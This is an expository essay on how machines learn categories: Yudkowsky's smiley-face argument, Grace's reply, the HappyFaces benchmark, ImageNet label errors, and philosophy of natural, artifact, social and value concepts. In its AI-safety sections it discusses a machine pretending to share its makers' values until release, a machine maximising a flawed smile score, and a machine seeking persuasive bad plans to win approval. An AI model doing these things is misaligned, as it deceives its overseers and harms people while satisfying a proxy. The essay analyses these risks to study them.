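In Yudkowsky's main example, the training data consist of three smiles labelled positive, and several frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. At least two rules fit these labels. The names used for the rules here were added to explain his example.

| Item | "A human smile" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
|---|---|---|
| The three training smiles | Yes | Yes |
| The frowns, cats, boat and car | No | No |
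| A new human smile | Yes | Yes |
| A molecular smiley face | No | Yes |

The labels alone can't show which rule is right. Yudkowsky backs this up by counting the possible rules. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. A rule says yes or no to each of them, which makes 2ᴺ possible rules. Every labelled picture rules out half of those that remain, so after n different pictures

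rules that still fit = 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ

For any given unlabelled picture, exactly half of these rules output yes. How the network classifies a new picture must therefore depend on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to settle on some rules rather than others.

This calculation gives no reason to expect a mistake about molecular smiley faces in particular, because it applies equally to the next ordinary photograph of a smiling person. Half of the remaining rules get that photograph wrong too, yet trained networks usually get such photographs right, so their inductive bias must often suit the task. A better reason to expect a mistake is that the training data contain nothing like molecular smiley faces, so engineers have had no chance to check whether the bias also suits such images.

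Yudkowsky then argues that whether the first rule is correct depends on what the user wants. Someone sorting works of art might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard would exclude molecular smiley faces because he doesn't want his machine to make them. Yudkowsky calls "smile," as Hibbard uses it, an "unnatural category" whose boundary depends on complicated human values.

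The Mona Lisa, like the stone lion, shows that the right label depends on what the label is for, but it is less clear that complicated values are needed to exclude the smiley face. If the purpose is to find out whether a person is happy, the smiley face fails because no person is there. A real person who smiles because of a drug, or out of politeness to an employer, is a harder case. Deciding whether the machine should produce more smiles of that kind does require a view about what is good for people.

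Yudkowsky's other example, the case of Terri Schiavo, is closer to open texture. Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to withdraw her life support. Yudkowsky argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine what to do in her case, because nobody labelling them would have needed to think about life support, so the considerations that matter had no influence on the labels. This example is stronger than the smiley face because informed people disagreed about Schiavo's case, so a machine could not have settled it by following a consensus.

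The essay ends with a separate objection. Suppose Hibbard's machine learned exactly which human expressions people call smiles. Yudkowsky says it would seem to work well as long as pleasing people was its only way to get smiles. Later it would fix people's faces in a permanent smile and copy them. The machine would classify every face correctly, and the mistake would be making smiles its goal.

### Grace's comparison with generated faces

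Yudkowsky had also argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as people's dislike of boredom, could make an otherwise good future worthless. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that one could call human faces fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose does not look normal. But programs that learn to generate faces from photographs don't leave out noses. Grace shows eight portraits from a website of generated faces, not cherry-picked, and all of them look normal. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, just as someone writing down human values from memory might leave out the dislike of boredom. A program that learns from many examples is less likely to make either mistake.

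Grace uses d for the distance between the values that engineers try to teach a machine and those it learns. People's values differ too, and most people would not regard a future shaped by someone else's values as a catastrophe, so d can be above zero as long as it is small enough. Grace expects more training data to reduce it. But she allows that it could be very large if training produced a machine that had some other goal and only pretended to share its makers' values until they released it.

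The comparison is good evidence that a machine can learn a concept that isn't simple. Grace also admits to once seeing a generated face of neon green goo. That mistake does no harm on a website, where the visitor can load another picture, but an equally rare mistake may be unacceptable when a machine makes irreversible decisions.

Critics of the comparison also reply that Grace's faces are typical samples, whereas a machine with a goal looks for whatever scores highest. Let h(x) be the score that people would give to a thing x, and let m(x) be the score from the learned measure. Then

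m(x) = h(x) + e(x)

where e(x) is the error. Testing on typical examples shows that the error is usually small. But a machine that searches for the highest m(x) will favour things with a large positive error, and a small average error doesn't limit how large a rare one can be.

Suppose one candidate in a billion is a meaningless pattern that people would score 0 but the smile detector would score 1, and the detector scores no real smile above 0.99. A test on a million random candidates has only about a 0.1% chance of including such a pattern. A search through a trillion would find about a thousand of them, all scoring higher than any real smile.

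Real models can score images highly for a category even when the images don't look like members of it. In the study of illusory faces by Chen and colleagues, one version of CLIP chose "human" more often for plain patches of colour than for the illusory faces. The model had to choose from a short list of labels, so the result doesn't show which picture it would score as most human.

Defenders of Grace's comparison answer that face generators produce likely images rather than searching for the one with the highest score. The likeliest image from a good generator is an ordinary face. So the strength of the comparison depends on how engineers use what a machine has learned. Grace's faces are a fair comparison if the machine produces typical examples of good behaviour, but they are much less reassuring if it searches for the highest-scoring outcome.

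Grace doubts that future machines will search so thoroughly. In the same essay, she describes a system of simple reactions, such as raising its hands when it is in the kitchen, that could reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to make it tidier. If thorough maximisers tend to do things their users hate, users have a reason to buy something less thorough. But Grace concedes that people also have incentives to choose machines that work out their own strategies, since this saves them the trouble. Her argument about faces is therefore reassuring only to the extent that incentives favour less thorough machines.

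### A language model's answer about smiley faces

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, commented on "Magical Categories" many years after it was published. He predicted that a language model would judge the smiley case correctly, tested one, and reported that it did. He concluded that the essay had been too pessimistic about how learning methods generalise.

Turner has a point about the essay. Yudkowsky called the real problem one of "communication", meaning that no training data could fully convey the boundary of a category such as "good". He also ridiculed the idea of training a network to play chess from winning and losing sequences of moves. Neural networks have since become central to the strongest chess programs, though these programs also search ahead, and the rules of chess determine exactly who has won.

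Other readers reply that Yudkowsky's main worry was always that a machine might understand perfectly what people mean and still pursue something else, just as a thief can know what counts as stealing. The essay supports both readings. Most of it is about learning the right boundary, but the passage about permanent smiles assumes that the machine has learned it. Turner's observation is evidence against the worry that a machine would misunderstand people, but it has little bearing on the worry that it would pursue something else anyway. A model's answer to a question shows that it can draw the boundary in words, but only its behaviour can show whether the boundary governs what it does.

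Engineers could try to connect the two by rewarding a machine whenever a language model approves of its plans. But the machine would then search for plans that get approval, and might find a bad plan with a persuasive description. This is the same problem as with high scores, although a good language model would be much harder to fool than a smile detector.

The smiley face is also now a poor test of unforeseen cases because the example is famous. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, includes a version in which a machine at first makes people smile and later turns to molecular smiley faces. The web text used to train a language model probably includes both the story and its moral. A case invented after the model was trained would be a fairer test.

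### HappyFaces: asking which reading people meant

If the training labels fit several rules, a machine could identify the main candidates and ask which one is intended. In 2022 the company Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a test of this ability. Each picture shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" printed on it. In the labelled training pictures, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the other faces always carry "SAD". A program could therefore match the labels either by recognising expressions or by reading the words.

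The program also receives unlabelled pictures, in some of which the face and the word conflict. It has to use these to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A person can then say which classifier is right about a conflicting picture, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". Unlike tests that reject unfamiliar images, this choice is meant to show what the user wants the program to do as well as how to label one picture.

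Two rules are not the only ones that fit the labelled pictures.

| Picture | Go by the face | Go by the word | "Happy" if either is happy | "Happy" only if both are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | Happy | Happy | Happy | Happy |
| Not smiling, "SAD" | Sad | Sad | Sad | Sad |
| Smiling, "SAD" | Happy | Sad | Happy | Sad |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | Sad | Happy | Happy | Sad |

To choose among all four rules, the program would have to ask about both kinds of conflicting picture. With k kinds of doubtful case, there are 2ᵏ possible rules, but k questions are enough to choose among them. Ten kinds would allow 1,024 rules and need only ten questions. The number of questions is therefore manageable if the program notices each kind of doubtful case, but this is difficult when nobody has foreseen it.

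Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI told Daniel Filan, in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that treating the faces as having only two readings is a human judgment. His example was a set of pictures with one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one. A program could equally use the upper left curve of a zero, or hundreds of other details. The features worth separating are those that don't always occur together in the unlabelled pictures.

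Armstrong calls the wider task "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept safely from the situations that defined it to new ones. Sometimes a concept has more than one natural successor. The everyday idea of temperature, for instance, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel.

Armstrong also discusses a machine that learns from videos of happy people. The rule that best fits its training data is to make more such videos, much as Hibbard's machine might make smiley faces. But Armstrong thinks that if the machine understood the world well, "make people happy" would be among the next-best rules, since happy people explain the videos far better than share prices or the moons of Jupiter do. If so, humans might only have to tell the machine that they mean the happy people, not the videos. Armstrong says he strongly believes this but has not proved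 it.

### Results on HappyFaces and similar data

HappyFaces is harder when the word and the expression conflict in few of the unlabelled pictures. A program that doesn't separate the two features at all can still score about 75%. For example, if both of its classifiers read the word, the word classifier gets everything right and the expression classifier gets half right. Aligned AI reported that its method scored 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled pictures had a conflict, and averaged 90.3% across conflict rates from 0% to 30%.

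DivDis, an earlier method, searches for classifiers whose answers on the unlabelled pictures are statistically independent. It worked best when about half of the pictures conflicted. With equal numbers of happy and sad pictures, independent classifiers would agree half the time. When only 10% of the pictures conflict, the two correct classifiers agree on 90%, so the independence criterion favours a different pair.

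These scores date from 2022, and the company that set the test also reported the record. They show that a program can separate two readings that its labels never distinguish if it sees some unlabelled examples where the readings conflict. Hibbard's machine would have had no molecular smiley faces to look at. Aligned AI says it eventually aims for a method that needs only one ambiguous image, or even one that the program has only predicted. A machine with that ability could ask about smiley faces before it made any, which would address Yudkowsky's point that correction comes too late.

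Other tests use training data in which a misleading feature usually, but not always, matches the label. The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of land birds and water birds, most of them on the matching background. A few water birds appear on land and a few land birds on water, so the labels provide only weak evidence that the task is to classify the bird rather than the background. Researchers usually report a method's accuracy on the group of pictures it classifies worst.

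It is hard to tell from these tests which methods are best. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared methods' scores on several of them. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Methods that did better on Waterbirds tended to do worse on NICO++, another image collection. The average scores on these two tests were very different, at 78.4% and 37.8%, but the methods' scores varied by similar amounts on both, so the disagreement cannot be explained by one test having become too easy. A high score on HappyFaces may likewise be a poor guide to how a method would do on other data.

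The Waterbirds dataset is also built on the assumption that everyone wants the program to classify the bird. An ecologist mapping wetlands might want it to classify the background. A method that always ignores the background would not work for the ecologist, but one that produced both classifications and prompted the user to choose could serve either user.

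## What makes a label true for species, artifacts and social categories

An ecologist can choose whether a program classifies the bird or the background in a photograph, but the ecologist's preference doesn't determine whether the bird is a gull or a duck. People's attitudes do, however, seem to help make a banknote money. Philosophers therefore usually separate natural kinds, such as gold and tigers, from artifacts, such as boats, and from social kinds, such as money and spouses. ImageNet has categories of all three kinds, including "horned viper", "sweatshirt" and "bridegroom", and a way of checking labels that works for one kind may not work for another.

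### Gold, water and two snakes

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that hidden structure determines what belongs to a natural kind. Pyrite can look like gold, but it is a compound of iron and sulphur, while gold is the element with 79 protons in each nucleus. On Kripke's view, people were talking about that element long before anyone had heard of protons. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. He held that this liquid is not water, and would not have been water even in 1750, when no chemist could have told the two apart, because "water" refers to whatever has the same nature as the liquid in our lakes.

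If Kripke and Putnam are right, everyone who labels a sample can agree on the label and still be wrong. Their view also explains why many philosophers deny that "gold" has open texture.

Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he relied on other people who knew the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour, and it gives a reason to let experts overrule crowd workers. A worker who accepts a picture of some other snake as a "horned viper" has made a mistake by herpetologists' standard, rather than used the name in a private sense. The worker relies on herpetologists for the name's meaning, as Putnam relied on botanists for the meaning of "elm".

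The "horned viper" photograph that Volkov and colleagues traced to a biologist in Utah shows a sidewinder, a rattlesnake from the deserts of North America. Sidewinders and horned vipers are only distantly related, but the team explains that they evolved to look so alike that non-experts can hardly tell them apart. The biologist's address is good evidence that the snake is a sidewinder, because wild horned vipers live in North Africa and the Middle East, not in America. It isn't proof, since biologists travel. Someone at the scene could have checked for a rattle on the snake's tail.

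### What twenty experts found

For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 experts on different groups of animals, all with at least graduate-level training, to review the 13,450 validation photographs in ImageNet's 269 categories of wild animals. The experts found that 12.3% had the wrong label. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and reached 60% in the horned viper category. Luccioni and Rolnick counted a label as correct when the experts were evenly split, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

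The table shows some of the categories with many errors.

| Category | Wrong labels | What the wrong photographs mostly show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
| Crane (the bird) | 22% | Herons and egrets |

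Most of these are plain errors. A kit fox is a particular species, but any young fox can be called a kit. A ladybird on a leaf is not a leaf beetle. Independent experts also nearly agree. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts accepted at most two of the 50 black-footed ferrets, and the expert Kisel and colleagues later hired accepted one.

Americans correctly call *Spinus tristis* a goldfinch. ImageNet's "goldfinch" label is wrong for this bird only because the category also includes the Latin name *Carduelis carduelis*, which belongs to a different species found in Europe, Africa and Asia. An ornithologist can identify the bird in a picture, but studying birds can't show whether the English or the Latin name defines the category. ImageNet's builders could have settled that by choosing one.

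An entomologist on the team had the same difficulty with "cricket". Scientists use the word strictly for one family, the "true crickets", and loosely for a much larger group that includes katydids, which people in Britain call bush-crickets. The entomologist knew the insect was a katydid and would not normally call it a cricket, but thought the label was not necessarily incorrect, since it depends on "where the classification boundary is set". Luccioni and Rolnick's experts found that 11.5% of the categories were unclear and 11.9% overlapped with another category. For instance, the horned viper category and a hognose snake category both include the name "sand viper".

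When the experts judged photographs and categories separately, they agreed fairly well, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the birds had only one expert, so nobody could check that person's answers. The bird experts could name the exact species in 86.8% of the bird photographs. In the rest, either the picture left out the features that distinguish the species, or the species can never be identified from photographs alone. Nearly all of those birds presumably still belonged to a definite species, just as a blurred face belongs to a definite person.

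### Clusters, hybrids and the vote on Pluto

Species fit the Kripke–Putnam view less well than gold does. Biologists have found no property that defines tigers the way atomic number 79 defines gold, because members of a species vary in their genes as well as in their looks. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism causes them to. Stripes, large teeth and a certain build keep appearing together in tigers because tigers interbreed and share ancestors. No single property is essential, so a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Boyd accepted that such kinds can have borderline cases that no discovery will resolve.

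A laboratory could measure the ancestry of a polecat-ferret hybrid, but conservationists who count polecats would still have to choose how much polecat ancestry a hybrid needs to be labelled a polecat.

Biologists also disagree about what a species is. Some define it as a group whose members can breed with one another, and others as a separate branch of the evolutionary tree. These definitions usually identify the same groups, but not always. African forest elephants and savanna elephants interbreed in some places where they meet, yet genetic evidence suggests that they have been largely separate for millions of years. The International Union for Conservation of Nature began assessing them as two species in 2021. The scientific name in ImageNet's "African elephant" category, *Loxodonta africana*, now normally means only the savanna elephant. The label on a photograph of a forest elephant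 could therefore have been correct when ImageNet's builders collected it but be incorrect today, if judged by the Latin name.

Astronomers faced a similar choice over Pluto. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in the solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. A draft from earlier that month would have kept Pluto as a planet and added three more. Hampton (2024) notes in *Varieties of Natural Concepts* that the vote changed both the definition of "planet" and what the word refers to. A spacecraft took detailed pictures of Pluto in 2015, but no picture could have shown whether the vote was right or wrong.

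The vote was not arbitrary, because a real gap separates Pluto from the eight planets, much as Boyd's theory would predict. The astronomer Steven Soter calculated that each planet outweighs everything else in its orbital zone by a factor of thousands, whereas Pluto weighs less than the other objects in its zone combined. But Pluto also has real similarities to the planets, including its round shape, and a geologist might care more about those. Astronomers can observe such gaps and similarities through telescopes, but they still have to decide which ones should define the word "planet".

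### Boats, sweaters and their makers' intentions

Boats share no hidden structure, and they may be made of wood, steel or concrete. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who studied how children name their drawings, argued that the maker's intention makes something a boat instead. Roughly, something is a boat if somebody intended to make a boat and succeeded. Kelemen and Carey (2007) defend the related view that an artifact's essence is the function its designer intended.

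Some evidence suggests that people think this way. When people are told that an object looks like an umbrella but was manufactured as a lampshade, they tend to call it a lampshade. Both British students and the Shuar, an indigenous people of the Amazon, tend to classify an object by its original purpose rather than its present use when the two conflict.

Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested whether function determines which category an artifact belongs to. They wrote descriptions of objects for 12 categories and asked people to rate whether each object belonged, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"), with 4 meaning "can't decide". In one experiment, 40 people read about objects with the usual function but a strange appearance. The sweater, for example, was a rubber garment worn over a shirt for warmth, with buckles across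 the back and sleeves ending in gloves.

In the other experiment, 56 people read about objects that looked normal but had a different function. Every version of the boat was wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides. In the "related" version, it held dangerous criminals offshore. In the "bizarre" version, it sheltered and transported marine animals being returned to the wild. In the last version, it collected samples automatically and nobody was allowed on board.

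| Appearance | Function | Average rating | Categories rated above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Usual | 6.58 and 6.54 | – |
| Strange | Usual | 4.35 | 7 of 12 |
| Normal | Related | 5.17 | 11 of 12 |
| Normal | Bizarre | 4.67 | 9 of 12 |
| Normal | Usual function impossible | 4.14 | 7 of 12 |

Malt and Johnson conclude that having the usual function is neither sufficient nor necessary for an object to belong to a category. The evidence against sufficiency is fairly convincing, since people rated five of the strange objects below the midpoint even though the objects had the usual function. The evidence against necessity is weaker. Objects without the usual function averaged 4.14, very close to "can't decide", which suggests that many were doubtful cases, not that people accepted them as boats or sweaters. The averages also don't show whether individuals were unsure or were confident but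 disagreed with each other.

These results are harder to reconcile with Kelemen and Carey's view than with Bloom's. The descriptions gave each object's purpose, but not the kind of thing its maker intended it to be. Someone who builds a crewless vessel with a sail and an anchor may well have meant to build a boat, and its familiar shape is good evidence of that. Bloom's view can therefore treat both form and function as clues to the maker's intention. But this flexibility limits what the view can explain, because defining a boat as something its maker meant to be a boat gives us little information about boats.

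Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, uses a theory from biology to explain where an artifact's function comes from, and rejects both the maker's intention and present use as its source. The function of hearts is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it. Similarly, chairs are for sitting on because people kept making them after finding earlier ones good to sit on. This theory explains why standing on a chair to change a light bulb does not give the chair the function of a ladder. It is harder to apply to a completely new invention, which has no earlier versions.

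### White cream on skin

The choice between these theories can affect an image label, as with the white cream that ImageNet's relabellers took for body paint at a festival and sunscreen on a beach. The tube would normally show which it was, but suppose the person at the festival had painted stripes on their face with thick white sunscreen. The manufacturer made the cream to protect skin from the sun, and the wearer is using it as decoration. A chemical test might not help, since titanium dioxide is an ingredient of some sunscreens and also a common white pigment. Even with these facts, and an interview with the wearer, a labeller would need to know whether the category records the product or its use. A researcher studying protection against sunburn would want "sunscreen", as long as the layer was thick enough to work, while someone cataloguing festival costumes would want "body paint".

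Plans, receipts and witnesses can show what a maker intended and what people later did with an object, but not which of these the label should follow when they conflict. People seem to recognise this. Malt and Johnson report earlier experiments in which people were more willing to say "you can call it whichever you want" about a hard-to-classify artifact than about a hard-to-classify natural kind.

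Experiments that Hampton summarises suggest the same. When researchers gradually changed the description of a building from a church to an art gallery, the share of participants calling it a church fell steadily, and the shares for "church" and "art gallery" tended to add up to one. When the researchers mixed the features of two animals, participants were reluctant to put the result in either category. Participants apparently thought of the building as one thing or the other, depending on the balance of its features, but suspected that the animal was really neither.

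People may also accept one label for an artifact but reject a broader label that seems to follow from it. Volkov and colleagues' software adds broader categories automatically, so anything labelled "agaric" is also labelled "mushroom". This works because every agaric is a mushroom. But Hampton found that people call a child's car seat a chair and say that chairs are furniture, yet deny that a car seat is furniture. Software that added "furniture" to every chair would give the car seat a label that most people reject.

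### Money, marriage and what a category ought to be

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle argued that money and marriage exist because people collectively accept rules of the form

X counts as Y in context C

For example, a piece of paper properly issued by the Federal Reserve (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). Its physical properties alone don't let it buy anything, whereas a boat floats regardless of what people think of it. If everybody permanently stopped accepting this rule, dollar bills would no longer be money.

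People accept a rule for what counts as money, and whether a particular bill satisfies that rule is a matter of fact that everyone may get wrong. Searle points out that a bill could fall through a crack in the floor of the printing works and still be money, although nobody ever thought about it. A perfect forgery could pass through a thousand hands without becoming money. A camera cannot detect a bill's history, just as it cannot detect the atoms in a lump of gold.

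A photograph labelled "bridegroom" is similar. The man in the suit may be the groom, the best man or an actor, and a marriage register would normally settle which. But a register could not settle whether two men could marry each other in the Netherlands. Parliament had to decide that, and a new law first allowed it in April 2001. Unlike the vote on Pluto, which changed only a name, the Dutch law gave couples a legal status they could not have had before.

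Social rules can be as exact as scientific definitions. Hampton, who once served on a London jury, recalls how the judge defined receiving stolen goods. The accused must have had the property, it must already have been stolen, and the accused must have known that. A jury can investigate all three conditions. However, the people who write such rules rarely foresee every case. Hampton's example is electric scooters, which forced authorities to revise their rules for city streets. He also mentions the British argument over whether gatherings during the COVID-19 lockdowns were parties or work events. Photographs of people holding drinks could not settle the argument, because the same drinks might appear at either kind of event.

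The philosopher Sally Haslanger asks what a category ought to be, and argues that people should consider what they need a social category for and define it to serve that purpose. She proposed in 2000 that, for the purpose of fighting injustice, "woman" should mean roughly a person whom society subordinates because of real or imagined female bodily features. Critics object that this would exclude women who are not subordinated, and Katharine Jenkins has argued that it would also exclude some trans women. Surveys could show whom the definition leaves out and what would happen if people adopted it, but not, by themselves, whether those consequences are acceptable.

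Haslanger also notes that an official category can differ from the one people use in practice. A school may officially take "parent" to mean a mother or father, while its staff send letters for parents to whichever adults look after the child. A researcher labelling photographs of "parents" might therefore get different answers from birth certificates and from the school's staff. The correct answer depends on whether the researcher is studying the inheritance of eye colour or who collects children from school.

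### Where the kinds overlap

Several cases don't fit an ordering that runs from natural kinds, which people discover, through artifacts to social kinds, which people decide on. Astronomers voted on the meaning of "planet", even though it is about as natural a kind as there could be. Economists can discover a social fact that nobody had accepted or even noticed. The philosopher Amie Thomasson gives the example of a recession, which can happen in a society that has no concept of one. Searle's rule does not apply to recessions directly, though he can reply that they result from things it does apply to, such as money.

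Many things belong to more than one kind. A banknote is both an artifact and money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists restaurants and software among the things philosophers have proposed counting as artifacts, and a restaurant usually needs a licence and customers as well as someone who intended to open it.

Dog breeds have features of species, artifacts and social categories. Luccioni and Rolnick left ImageNet's 127 categories of domestic animals out of their review because these animals depend on people. Those categories include the Norwich terrier, which has upright ears, and the Norfolk terrier, whose ears fold over. A dog's ears and ancestry are biological facts, but breeders chose which dogs to mate for the ears they wanted, so the dogs are also partly designed. In Britain, the two were officially a single breed until the Kennel Club separated them in 1964. A small terrier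 with folded ears photographed in 1960 would have been a Norwich terrier under the rules of the time, but most people would now label the photograph "Norfolk terrier".

Hampton arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The top level contains concepts that experts develop to fit physical and social reality. The next contains concepts that depend on how a community talks, and the lowest contains personal ones, such as a taste in wine that only one drinker has noticed. Hampton says a concept can move between levels or have different roles in different contexts. For example, people defer to biology when asked whether a whale is a fish, but they still find whales more typical of fish, and seahorses less typical, than their membership would suggest.

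Whether a label is true therefore usually depends on a decision about what the category covers and on facts about the thing in the picture, for species, artifacts and social categories alike. The facts constrain the decision more in some cases than in others. Soter's gap between Pluto and the planets existed before anyone voted, and it gave astronomers a reason to draw the line where they did. No comparable gap separates a church that is turning into an art gallery from one that has already become a gallery.

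Another of Hampton's experiments suggests a way to tell whether annotators are unsure because they lack facts or because the category has no sharp boundary. People answered general-knowledge questions and judged whether things belonged to categories, then repeated both tasks later. Letting them separate clear answers from uncertain ones made their general-knowledge answers more consistent. It didn't make their category judgments more consistent, because people were as inconsistent about which things were clear members as about which were members at all. If this carries over to photographs, a "not sure" button will help annotators set aside a bird that is too far away to identify, but will do little to make their furniture labels more reliable.

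## Whether value concepts differ in kind or in degree

The Kennel Club could decide which dogs count as Norfolk terriers, but no organisation can decide what counts as "cruel" or "good". Some philosophers think value concepts differ in kind from concepts like "terrier" or "gun". Others think they merely have more disputed cases. Grace's comparison of learned values with learned faces looks stronger if value concepts differ only in degree, and Yudkowsky's objection looks stronger if they differ in kind.

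### Purposes that come from outside

As with the stone lion, people can usually agree on whether a toy gun counts as a gun once they know what the label is for. "Good" sometimes works the same way. A surgeon and a cook need different knives, and anyone who knows either job can say which knife is good for it.

But people also ask whether a job is worth doing. In a dispute over whether to withdraw a patient's life support, saying that the purpose is to prevent suffering doesn't help, because the other side thinks it should be to preserve life.

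In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore made a related point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* calls the open question argument. Suppose someone defines "good" as "maximally conducing to human welfare". A person can accept that a policy does this and still sensibly ask whether it is good, but someone who asked whether a bachelor was unmarried would show that they didn't know what "bachelor" means. Moore concluded that no definition of this sort could be correct.

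The usual reply is that someone in 1750 could sensibly have asked whether water was H₂O, even though it was. An open question may therefore show only that people have not yet discovered what goodness is.

### Disputes in which nobody misuses the word

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins by comparing two disputes about a picture. In the first, one person says the picture is in oils, and another says it is in tempera, a paint often made with egg. They agree on how to use the word "oils", so a chemist could settle the matter. In the second, they argue over whether the picture is a work of art. They may know everything about the picture and still disagree about how to use the phrase "work of art".

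Gallie called concepts such as art, democracy and social justice "essentially contested". People use them to credit something with a valued achievement that has several parts, and they can reasonably weigh the parts differently. For example, one person may call a country democratic because voters can remove the government, while another denies it because few citizens take part in decisions. Neither person is misusing the word. Gallie distinguished such disputes from confusion by requiring both sides to trace their use of the word to a shared example or tradition.

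Most of this also applies to some object categories. For example, astronomers and geologists can weigh a planet's shape and orbit differently. Gallie also said that changing circumstances can modify a contested concept in ways nobody can predict, which sounds much like open texture. But "planet" doesn't name a valued achievement, although some of the public protests over Pluto's "demotion" suggest that people thought of being a planet as an honour. So evaluation, more than complexity, distinguishes Gallie's concepts from these object categories.

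### "Good" as a natural kind, and Moral Twin Earth

Boyd thought his account of tigers as clusters of properties also applied to goodness. On his view, the things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life, tend to support one another. "Good" refers to this cluster, and people can learn more about it by observing which ways of living succeed. The cluster may have borderline cases, as species do. If Boyd is right, a dispute about what is good resembles a dispute about gold before protons were discovered.

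Boyd's account has to explain how "good" comes to refer to the cluster. He proposed that a word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use. A property does this when it tends, over time, to make what people say with the word roughly true, as H₂O does for "water".

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons designed a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, to show that moral words do not work like this. In Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, the target is the whole family of theories, including Boyd's, that treat "good" and "right" much like the names of natural kinds. The argument has four steps:

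1. Suppose that on Earth the property that regulates the use of "right" is producing the best overall results.
2. Suppose there is another planet whose people also use "right" to guide their choices and to praise and blame one another. There, the property that regulates the word is conformity to certain duties, whatever the results.
3. An Earthling says that it is right to kill one person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says that it is not. On Boyd's theory the two words refer to different properties, so both statements can be true and the speakers are talking past each other, as when "water" means H₂O on one planet and XYZ on another.
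4. But the speakers seem to disagree. So "right" does not get its reference in the way that "water" does.

*Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives a similar example in which maximising happiness regulates what people on Earth praise.

Critics have attacked the fourth step in several ways. Some say the story leaves out too much detail and stops being convincing once someone fills it in. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, replies that "good" is relative to a kind of thing, so what is good for Earthlings might differ from what is good for Twin Earthlings. Jorn Sonderholm argued that people's intuitions about the case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend those intuitions.

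The two speakers may also disagree about what to do, even if their words have different meanings. Two people planning a meal disagree if one says "Let's have fish" and the other says "Let's have steak", though neither has stated a fact. This reply may rescue Boyd's theory of reference, but anyone who gives it concedes that moral disputes have something that disputes about water lack.

Chemists could end a dispute over "water" by writing "H₂O" and "XYZ" instead. Moralists from the two planets could likewise write "Earth-right" and "Twin-right" and agree on which acts have each property, but somebody deciding whether to kill one person to save five would still have to choose which property to follow.

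### From a verdict to an action

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts that realism about goodness may be as "cheap" as realism about other high-level properties, but many realists wanted more than this. The paper quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who wrote that people deciding what to do must think as if some properties had a conclusive "to-be-doneness".

Labels for objects can affect actions too. A driver who recognises a stopped school bus has to stop because of traffic law, and a walker who labels a mushroom "poisonous" will avoid it to stay alive. Someone who wants to poison a rival can accept the same label and pick the mushroom. Calling the poisoner's plan wrong, however, is meant to give a reason against it whatever the poisoner wants.

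People can make a moral judgment without acting on it. A thief may know that stealing is wrong and steal anyway, but the claim is only that the thief has a reason not to. Philosophers disagree about whether some reasons hold regardless of what a person wants, but they have no similar dispute about the word "terrier".

### "Cruel", "rude" and "weed"

The contrast is less sharp for words that describe and evaluate at once. The philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as cruelty, courage and treachery "thick", and concepts such as good and right "thin". Facts limit how thick concepts can be used. Somebody who calls a dentist cruel for giving an injection, knowing that it spares the patient worse pain, has probably misunderstood the word. A photograph may show a clear case of cruelty, such as a man beating a tethered dog.

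The philosopher John McDowell doubted that a thick concept like "cruel" could always be split into a description, such as "causes suffering on purpose", and a negative verdict. If it could, a machine could learn the description like any other category. But this description also covers many surgical operations and marathon training. McDowell argued that someone who didn't understand the point of a thick concept might be unable to predict which new cases its users would include, because those cases might have nothing else in common.

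McDowell's argument is a reason for caution about unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't show that a machine could never learn to apply "cruel" as people do. Someone can understand the point of a concept without sharing it, as an atheist can learn what believers call blasphemous.

Some object names are also partly evaluative. A weed is roughly a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so a dandelion may be a weed in a lawn and a crop in the next field. "Weed" is easier to deal with than "cruel" because the gardener's wishes usually settle whether a plant is a weed, while the wishes of a person who beats a dog don't settle whether the beating is cruel.

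### Moral vagueness

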